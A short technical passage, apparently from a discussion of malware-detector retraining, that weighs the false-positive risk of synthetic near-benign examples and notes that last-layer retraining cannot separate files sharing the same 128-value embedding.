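The main risk is more false positives. With α at 0.1, a synthetic example is still very close to the benign file it came from, but the detector is trained to label it malicious. Similar benign files may then cross the threshold too, so any gain in recall needs to be measured at a fixed false-positive rate. Retraining the last layer also cannot separate files for which the earlier layers produce the same output. If an attacker can give a malicious file the same 128 numbers as a benign one, the detector will label both the same way, however many synthetic examples it has trained on.
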